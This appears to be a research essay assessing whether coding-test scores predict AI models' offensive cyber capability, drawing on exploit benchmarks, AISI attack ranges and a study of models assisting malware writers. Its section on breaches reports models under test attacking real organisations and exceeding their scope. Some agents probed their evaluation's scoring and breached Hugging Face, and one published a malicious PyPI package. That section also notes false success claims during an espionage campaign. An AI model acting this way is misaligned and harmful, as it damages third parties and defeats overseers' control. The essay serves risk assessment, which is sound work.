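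During the new test, Astra found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit. This is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, because nobody had published those flaws. It also means the test measured more than the use of known flaws. OpenAI ran the test using special access to the model, with fewer restrictions than ordinary users have.

Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to the same commentary, slightly more than the 39.5% Neowin reports for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. If the conditions were similar, exploiting known flaws in a wide range of software remains difficult even for a model that has mastered ExploitBench.

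Results for Anthropic's later models are harder to find. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists only one ExploitBench score, the 78% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5, and has none for Claude Opus 5.5. The website describes the score as the share of targets captured, but the official leaderboard also reports an average across the 16 abilities, so it is unclear how 78% compares with Mythos Preview's 18 flaws out of 41.

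Some exploits don't involve any of the five stages. Irregular found that, on an up-to-date phone, Astra could get an app with permission only to read text messages to also change or delete them. Astra did this by finding a mistake in how the phone enforced its permissions. A benchmark built around crashes and memory would not have measured that skill.

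## Attacks of many steps, on simulated and real networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or computer. The files the attacker wants are often on a different machine, and the attacker may not know which one. To reach them, the attacker has to explore the network, collect passwords and use them to move from machine to machine. This can take dozens of steps, so the attacker also has to keep track of what has worked and find another way when something fails.

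Cyber ranges test this kind of work on simulated networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, then began building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that it did so because the challenges were unrealistic and too simple, and represented little of the monitoring that real defenders do.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk of real operations. For models that fail in this way, such tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, because they don't show these failures and so make the models look more capable than they are.

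Models can score much lower on whole attack scenarios than on single tasks. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, it scored 100% on single network-attack tasks and 59% on whole scenarios. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 27%, so the two models were six percentage points apart on single tasks but 32 points apart on scenarios. The need to link tasks together may not explain the whole drop, because some of the scenarios may also contain harder tasks.

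### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. The network has about 20 computers, divided among four separate sections called subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

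Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. That is far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness condensed the record as the attack went on. The model therefore depended partly on the harness to keep track of its progress.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives results for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

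| Model | Average step reached | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The gap between the two Mythos Preview results is weak evidence of improvement, because chance would produce one at least that large about 37% of the time if both versions were equally good. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. It simulates an attack on the systems that control physical equipment. The April version never finished it, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

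By the summer of 2026, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. The best two finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The strongest US models reached step 28.5 on average.

Kimi K3 succeeded once, but on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, it never ran its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models did so with an average of 20. A model can therefore take over a small, weakly defended network without being able to write a complete browser exploit.

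The range is easier than a real network. Its builders deliberately put a route through it, and the model starts inside. The range has no defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, argues that tests now probably need active defenders. It adds that such tests are much more expensive to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

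Evaluators also need to check how a model completed a task. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### How errors add up

Long attacks are hard partly because there are so many chances to fail. If an attack has n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish 32 steps in a row in only 19% of attempts. If it can retry each failed step once, it gets stuck on a step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and it finishes about 92% of attempts. To do as well without retries, it would have to succeed at 99.75% of steps, which means one-twentieth as many errors. Recovering from errors therefore helps more here than any likely improvement in skill at a single step.

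A retry helps only if the model detects the failure. If it detected half of its failures, it would finish about 43% of its attempts. The second try also needs a reasonable chance of working, and a model that lacks the skill for a step will probably fail it again.

The results on The Last Ones suggest that some steps are much harder than others. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts, and would finish none of ten about 9% of the time.

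GLM-5.2 is a clearer example of this. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The number of steps completed doesn't show which of these is the cause.

A larger token budget gives a model more chances to recover from mistakes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A run of that length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

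On a defended network, though, the same arithmetic works against the attacker. If a security team has a 5% chance of noticing each step, an attacker would get through 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, and every retry would give the team another chance to notice. A model that succeeds on The Last Ones by trying things until one works could do badly against such a team.

A coding interview barely tests recovery from mistakes, because they usually show up within minutes. An attacker who misjudges one machine may not find out until several steps later, and then has to work out which earlier decision was wrong.

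### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR, a research non-profit, developed this method and uses it mainly for software engineering. AISI applies it to narrow, self-contained cyber tasks that test skills such as reverse engineering or breaking into websites. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on tasks of this kind.

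A doubling time converts to yearly growth like this:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

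The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months cover different periods, so the change doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up that winter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* traced horizons back to early 2023 and described its 8-month figure as an upper bound. The 4.7-month estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pattern from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, with doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Both sets of figures fit an acceleration that began in about 2024.

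The measurements have become less useful as the models have improved. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Although AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI can no longer use these tasks to measure how long a task has to be before such models start to fail.

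The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, less than twice as long as the longest of those tasks. Even with 40 times the token budget, the newer Mythos Preview failed four of its ten attempts. The extra length may explain some of these failures, but so may the need to connect many different tasks, which a horizon based on self-contained tasks doesn't capture.

### Zero Energy, a range with defences

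AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its security controls are stronger than those in The Last Ones, and, unlike in that range, nobody planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

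The models started without any login details and had to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, excluding one run lost to an unrelated technical fault. So few runs can't show that a model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

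Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

The models also formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its earlier ranges. A planted route means that a solution exists and limits how much a model has to invent, but on Zero Energy the models had to discover whether there was a way through at all.

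A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The network had automated protection on individual machines but no security team, human or AI. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards.

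AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since a better harness or a larger budget might improve their scores. But the models might do worse against a real company, where a security team could stop an attack that succeeds on the range.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

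Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets does not necessarily conflict with AISI's. Both organisations call their targets hardened, but they tested different systems, and there is no common standard for how much protection the word implies.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Evidence from real networks began to appear before any model had finished The Last Ones. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

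Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The model explored networks, tested for weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

Those few interventions may have contributed a lot. Suppose a person checks a 32-step attack at five points, dividing it into six stretches of five or six steps. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would get through a five-step stretch 77% of the time, and the person could have it repeat any stretch that failed. Claude needed this kind of checking because, according to Anthropic, it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery.

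Other security specialists doubted Anthropic's account and complained that it had not published technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which would have let others check for the same group. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The figure of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret. If it is a share of actions, it could be high even if people made every important decision.

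The attackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools, so the campaign is weak evidence that Claude could write new exploits or malware. But it does show that a model can contribute to intrusions into real organisations before it can finish a simulated attack alone. AISI tests models on its ranges without a human partner, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, so a low score on a range doesn't show that a model would be of little use to an attacker.

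### Breaches by models under test

In 2026, models also attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. The largest known case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that OpenAI's models first broke into some of OpenAI's internal systems and later reached Hugging Face.

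In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how their evaluation's scoring software worked. Saxe describes the agents as models in training, whereas METR describes the setting as a cyber evaluation.

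The breach showed that agents could get into a real company's systems, where nobody had arranged a route for them. It also involved cooperation on a scale that The Last Ones doesn't test. As with pass@12, many attempts can make up for a low success rate. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. The real agents shared information, so their chances were not independent.

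Large numbers also make an attack easier to notice. Hugging Face discovered the breach and disclosed it within days. Saxe said that models could do perhaps half of the first step of an attack two years earlier and can now do all of the steps, though not very stealthily.

OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the incident. If so, the breach shows what the models could do, but an ordinary customer could not easily have used them to do the same.

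Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the breaches dated back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. During one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public website from which programmers install Python code. The package ran on 15 systems.

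The package ran on those 15 systems, which no tester had set up. Most tests of malware lack this kind of evidence. Judging how reliable the package was would also require knowing how many systems it failed on and whether it achieved its purpose on the 15.

CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that AISI had an incident too. On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The models it was testing, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity directed at real people. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people will install.

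In September, AISI measured how often models attempt this kind of attack in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse were off. The rates depend on both willingness and ability, so Sol's lower rate doesn't show that it was less capable of such an attack.

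## How well coding ability predicts offensive ability

How well a coding interview predicts a model's performance on exploits and attacks depends on how closely the two skills are correlated across models. If models that code better are usually better at attacks too, a coding score is useful evidence.

There are good reasons to expect models that code well to be better at offensive work. Most of a malicious program is ordinary software. Exploit writers also read unfamiliar code closely, work out how a program uses memory and fix scripts that fail, all of which good programmers can do. Meta tested its coding model CWM for hacking skill because, as *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains, strong coding models "may also be capable of automating various cybersecurity tasks". CWM did no better than other open models on security questions and capture-the-flag challenges. Whether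 that result counts against the link between coding and offensive ability depends on how much better CWM was at coding than those models.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as psychologists found with people more than a century ago. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between tests from different categories, such as coding and maths (0.68), as between tests from the same category (0.79).

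*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. Zhu analyzed 96 entries from a July 2026 leaderboard, each a model at one effort setting with scores on all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. A model that codes well is therefore probably good at many other things, which might include hacking.

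Much of this agreement comes from the calendar. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. Newer models do better at nearly everything, so two tests can rank models alike even if the skills have nothing else in common, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. A standard formula removes the effect of date:

correlation among models of the same age = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

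Here r is the correlation between coding and hacking scores, and a and b are the correlations of each score with release date. Suppose r is 0.73, like Epoch's median, and a and b are both 0.71, which would match Zhu's finding about release date. Among models of the same age, the correlation would then be a little over 0.45, and coding scores would account for about 21% of the variation in hacking scores, down from 53% among models of all ages.

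Adjusting real scores has had a smaller effect in the same direction. Zhu describes a study in which Kearns adjusted an older leaderboard for model size, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu also points out that the part of a score that varies with release date includes real progress. A coding score therefore helps distinguish a 2026 model from a 2023 model, though the release date would too. It helps less in comparing two models released in the same month.

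These studies also contain hardly any security tests. Zhu's benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, correlates at 0.93 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. But it lists groups of tests for coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing in the index, and none for security.

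Researchers disagree on how many separate abilities models have. The studies Zhu reviews found one, three or eight factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding which factors to keep. *ADELE technical blog* says such conflicts arise when certain preconditions aren't met, including that the tests cover most of the relevant abilities. A set of tests without security tasks can't show whether hacking is a separate ability.

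Models do specialise in other areas. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better at software engineering, and worse at maths, than their general scores would suggest. Zhu also tried to predict scores on each benchmark from the other eleven. With the methods that predicted best, three factors did slightly better than one, so a single measure of general ability misses some of what predicts benchmark scores.

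### An index for cyber skill

Epoch has built separate indices for coding and cyber skill, which might seem to allow a direct comparison. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind them:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates C from benchmarks in only one area. The general index contained almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 for this purpose.

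Epoch AI scales its coding and cyber indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so their rising together over time isn't evidence of a link between them. Sudden jumps by single models are still visible. In June 2026, Epoch placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Strong models from the same spring can therefore differ a good deal in offensive skill, although the two ranges overlap.

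Neither Epoch nor Zhu reports a correlation between coding and cyber scores. The 0.73 in the illustration above comes from other kinds of test, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Where developers think the skill came from

The best-known claim that hacking skill grows out of coding skill is Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it did not train the model on security tasks and that the model's hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic says a similar explanation is likely for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither explanation separates the effect of coding from that of the other skills. If coding, reasoning and autonomy all improved together, the gains in hacking may have come mostly from a better ability to keep going through a long task.

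Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls it the new state of the art on coding and knowledge-work evaluations. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes it as comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some, but "substantially behind" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

Quartz (2026) gives figures from one of Anthropic's tests, in which a model looks for flaws in software and then tries to exploit them. Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 produced working exploits on only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. If the two models were equally skilled, a split of the 17 successes at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Anthropic's conclusion also rests on several other cyber tests.

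Coding ability seems to predict how well a model finds flaws better than how well it exploits them. This fits Epoch's analysis of Mythos Preview, which concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities and that the clear advance was in exploits. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

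A likely reason is that programmers look for mistakes whenever they review a colleague's code, but seldom have to exploit one.

It is less clear why Opus 5 fell behind. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with reports that Mythos Preview had no security training either. Mythos 5 may have had some, but Anthropic describes it as only modestly better on cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which therefore already had most of that skill. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, treats the missing training as only part of the explanation and suggests that the size of the Mythos models may be another part. The coding evaluations on which Opus 5 did so well did not detect the difference.

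Developers can also weaken the link on purpose. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had tried to reduce certain cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, a model with large gains in coding. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged its cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, it did worse than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.7 refused some of the tasks, part of that difference would reflect unwillingness rather than lower ability. Still, a correlation across past models depends on how their developers trained them, so it may not hold for a future model whose developer has held back its offensive skills or trained it to attack.

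Beam's developer removed collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from its training data, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The developer still judged Beam's offensive ability to be "competent but clearly bounded" on 40 single-skill challenges and 10 longer scenarios from Irregular. This supports the idea that general skill carries over to offensive tasks, unless the filtering missed a lot. Only a comparison with an unfiltered version of Beam could show how much skill the filtering removed.

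### Knowing about security and attacking systems

People who know programming and security have usually practiced for years, but a model's test score doesn't show that it has similar experience. If attacking well depends on that experience, a model could know a lot about security and still attack badly.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) tested this by giving models knowledge questions and practical tasks. It summarises the scores as 70–89% on knowledge and 20–50% on execution. These ranges are loose, since some knowledge scores were as low as 61% and one model solved 75% of the basic challenges. A gap between the two scores is weak evidence by itself, because the practical tasks may simply be harder.

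Pairs of models with similar knowledge are more informative:

| Test | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | alias1 | alias0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval (security questions) | 70% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| CTIBench (threat facts) | 73% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| CTIBench (threat reasoning) | 61% | 63% | 74% | 74% |
| CyberMetric (security questions) | 87% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 28% | 10% | 31% | 14% |

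GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B averaged almost the same score on the knowledge tests, but GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many Cybench challenges. alias0 did at least as well as alias1 on three of the four knowledge tests but solved fewer than half as many challenges.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias0 and alias1, and Cybench has only about 40 challenges, so the exact ratios are uncertain. All four models are from 2025 or earlier. But the same pattern appears in two pairs of models, which is reasonable evidence that security knowledge doesn't determine attack ability. *CAIBench* doesn't include a coding test, but coding ability might predict attack ability better than security knowledge does, because a programmer, like an attacker, has to make something work.

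Professional exams raise a similar problem. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from security and networking certifications, for which the usual pass mark is about 80%. The top models passed on questions from Cisco, the network equipment maker, but the best score on questions about configuring Fortinet's security products was 62.4%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on questions about a formal standard for industrial systems, and a later Claude model did worse.

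Passing the Cisco exam didn't guarantee that a model would pass the Fortinet exam, even though both cover network security and neither requires carrying out an attack. The questions came from public websites where people share exam material, so the models may have seen them in training and scored higher as a result.

Coding ability doesn't guarantee even the defensive skill of writing secure code. In 2023, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* found that models with better coding ability were more likely to suggest insecure code, though those models are now long out of date.

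Skills within hacking also develop unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models were particularly good at finding flaws in public code, for which there is plenty of training data. But results from tests that provide source code did not reliably carry over to targets whose code an attacker can't read. Some models have since made progress on such targets, as Mythos Preview did on Windows. Coding interviews still test the easier case, because they supply everything the programmer needs to read.

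### How much a pass changes the probability

Passing a coding interview is strong evidence of offensive ability only if coding ability and offensive ability are strongly linked. Suppose 10 of 100 models can build working exploits, and all 10 pass a coding interview. Before the interview, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of having this ability.

If 10 of 100 models can build exploits and all 10 pass the interview, the value of a pass as evidence depends on how many of the other 90 also pass. If 9 do, 10 of the 19 passing models can build exploits, so a pass raises the probability that a model can build them from 10% to 53%. If 81 do, the proportion is 10 of 91, and a pass raises the probability only to 11%.

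Coding interviews in 2026 probably resemble the second case. Elicit and Anthropic both had to replace tests that models could pass, yet none of the eight public models on ExploitBench ran its own code in the plain harness. Several of those models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, would very likely pass an interview. Nearly all strong models can pass the test, so a pass is almost no help in identifying which of them can write browser exploits.

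Harder coding tests remain more useful because models' scores on them still vary. For example, models differ widely in how many cycles they need on Anthropic's take-home test. A graded result like this might help predict exploit skill, though Opus 5 shows that a model can be a leader on coding evaluations and still be well behind in exploit skill.

The share of models that can build exploits matters as well. Suppose that half of the 100 models could build exploits, that all 50 passed, and that 45 of the other 50 passed too. A model that passed would again have a 53% chance of being able to build exploits, but that is less than three percentage points above the 50% chance it had before the interview. As models improve, hacking ability may become common among those that pass interviews, but the interview would still be a poor way to find out which ones have it.

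### When a model fails

The reverse inference is that a model that fails a coding interview is safe. In the example above, this is always correct because all 10 exploit builders passed, so no model that failed could build exploits. The inference would be wrong about any exploit builder that failed, and the table adds versions in which one of the 10 does.

| Exploit builders that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of being an exploit builder after a pass | Chance after a fail |
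|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 53% | 0% |
| 10 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 11% | 0% |
| 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 50% | 1% |
| 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 10% | 10% |

One model that fails the coding test but can build an exploit matters little if the test is selective, because many other models also fail. If the test is saturated, so few models fail that this one is a tenth of them, and failing is then worthless as evidence that a model can't build exploits.

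Weak elicitation can easily produce exceptions. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives an example from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities. Scores on a set of buffer overflow tests went from 2% to 71% when the team switched from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo and used a better harness. Because both changed, the example doesn't show how much the harness contributed. But someone who relied on the first score would soon have badly underestimated what models could do.

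A model's abilities can also change after the test. Meta notes in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning, in which the tester gives a model extra training to bring out harmful skills. Attackers can do the same with any model they can download, so a failure by the released version doesn't show what a retrained version could do.

A model that really is a poor programmer can still be useful to an attacker, as in Carlini's blackmail example. Failing a coding test best supports the narrow conclusion that a model that can't solve simple coding problems under good conditions is unlikely to build a memory exploit without help, because the exploit is itself a difficult program.

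### Tests that reassure more than they alarm

The essay on Planned Obsolescence argues that many tests for dangerous abilities are lopsided in this way. If a model fails, it is probably safe, but if it passes, people can still dispute whether it is dangerous. Its example is biological weapons. A model that passes a test of biology facts may be unable to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. If it can do that, it may still be unable to teach a beginner the work. If it can teach a beginner, critics can say that the virus in the test was too easy to make, that terrorists lack proper laboratories, or that planning and obtaining materials would stop them anyway.

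Each objection may be correct, but the essay warns that evaluators respond by making the tests a little harder each time, and a model could become dangerous before anyone has a test that would convince the doubters. It proposes agreeing in advance on a test that would settle the matter. In the test it describes, beginners would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. One reader thought that if both groups did well, that would be bad news, but safeguards on models would then do little to reduce the risk. Hutchins makes a similar point about malware that criminals can already buy.

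Tests of hacking have developed in much the same way, from capture-the-flag challenges to Zero Energy, and at each stage there was good reason to doubt that the results would apply to real targets. But evaluators of hacking have an advantage because they can build a realistic target without endangering anyone outside it, as long as the model stays inside.

Dangerous-capability tests are lopsided in this way when they measure something that an attacker needs but that many harmless models also have, as coding interviews do. In ExploitBench's final stage, passes are more conclusive than failures. A model that runs its own code through a browser flaw has shown the skill itself, unless it copied the method. A failure may depend on the harness, since GPT-5.5 failed in the plain one but succeeded once with Codex. Evaluators need both kinds of test to draw conclusions from both passes and failures.

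### Which meaning of "write malware" a pass supports

Passing a coding interview is good evidence that a model can write the routine parts of a malicious program, since these are ordinary code and short coding problems test much the same skill. It is moderate evidence that the model can write a complete program, which is longer and harder to make reliable. Both conclusions are weaker if the model may have memorised the answers, though custom questions can reduce that risk.

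Passing a coding interview is weak evidence that a model can write a working exploit. Coding and exploit writing probably improve together from older to newer models because both depend on general ability, and coding ability seems to predict fairly well how good a model is at finding flaws. But nearly all the strong models of 2026 would pass the interview, and their exploit skills range from almost none to taking full control of a program.

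Passing a coding interview is even weaker evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack, because much of an attack isn't programming. Success on long agentic coding tasks might be a better sign, since they require some of the persistence that an attack does. But Opus 5 made some of its largest gains in that kind of coding, and Anthropic still found it less capable than Mythos 5 on cyber tasks.

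## How test scores become judgements of risk

People who infer hacking skill from coding scores often go on to a second inference, from hacking skill to harm. Even a perfect measure of skill wouldn't settle that, because harm also depends on who uses the model and what they do with it. In outline:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Most tests of offensive coding ability estimate only the chance that an attack succeeds, but harm also depends on how many attackers use the model and how many attempts they make. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The yearly harm is $5 million. If a model doubles every attacker's chance of success, the harm doubles too. If only 50 of the attackers use that model, the harm rises by 5%. A model that leaves the chance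 of success unchanged but lets every attacker make ten times as many attempts raises the harm to $50 million.

### The 2025 critique

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) objected in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that many papers treat success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of risk. They proposed a fuller assessment that starts by naming a specific misuse, then estimates how often attackers would try it and how much damage would follow.

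How often attackers use a model depends partly on how reliably it does the task. It also depends on whether the model cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims at once, reduces the skill they need, or gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether the model makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people attack.

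Lukošiūtė and Swanda used phishing, or sending fraudulent messages, to show why a model's ability isn't enough to judge risk. Models could already write convincing phishing emails cheaply, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing attacks in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group recorded a sharp fall in phishing when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that attackers had been short of web addresses, not well-written emails. However, the counts don't show whether each email became more effective, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models.

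The case study tested models as assistants to a human attacker. Its 100 technical questions were based on known attack techniques and worded neutrally, as a working programmer might word them. A program checked each answer for expected phrases or ran the resulting script in isolation. The study also included requests for the same kinds of help with the malicious purpose stated openly.

| Model | Complied, purpose stated | Complied, neutral wording | Correct, neutral wording |
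|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

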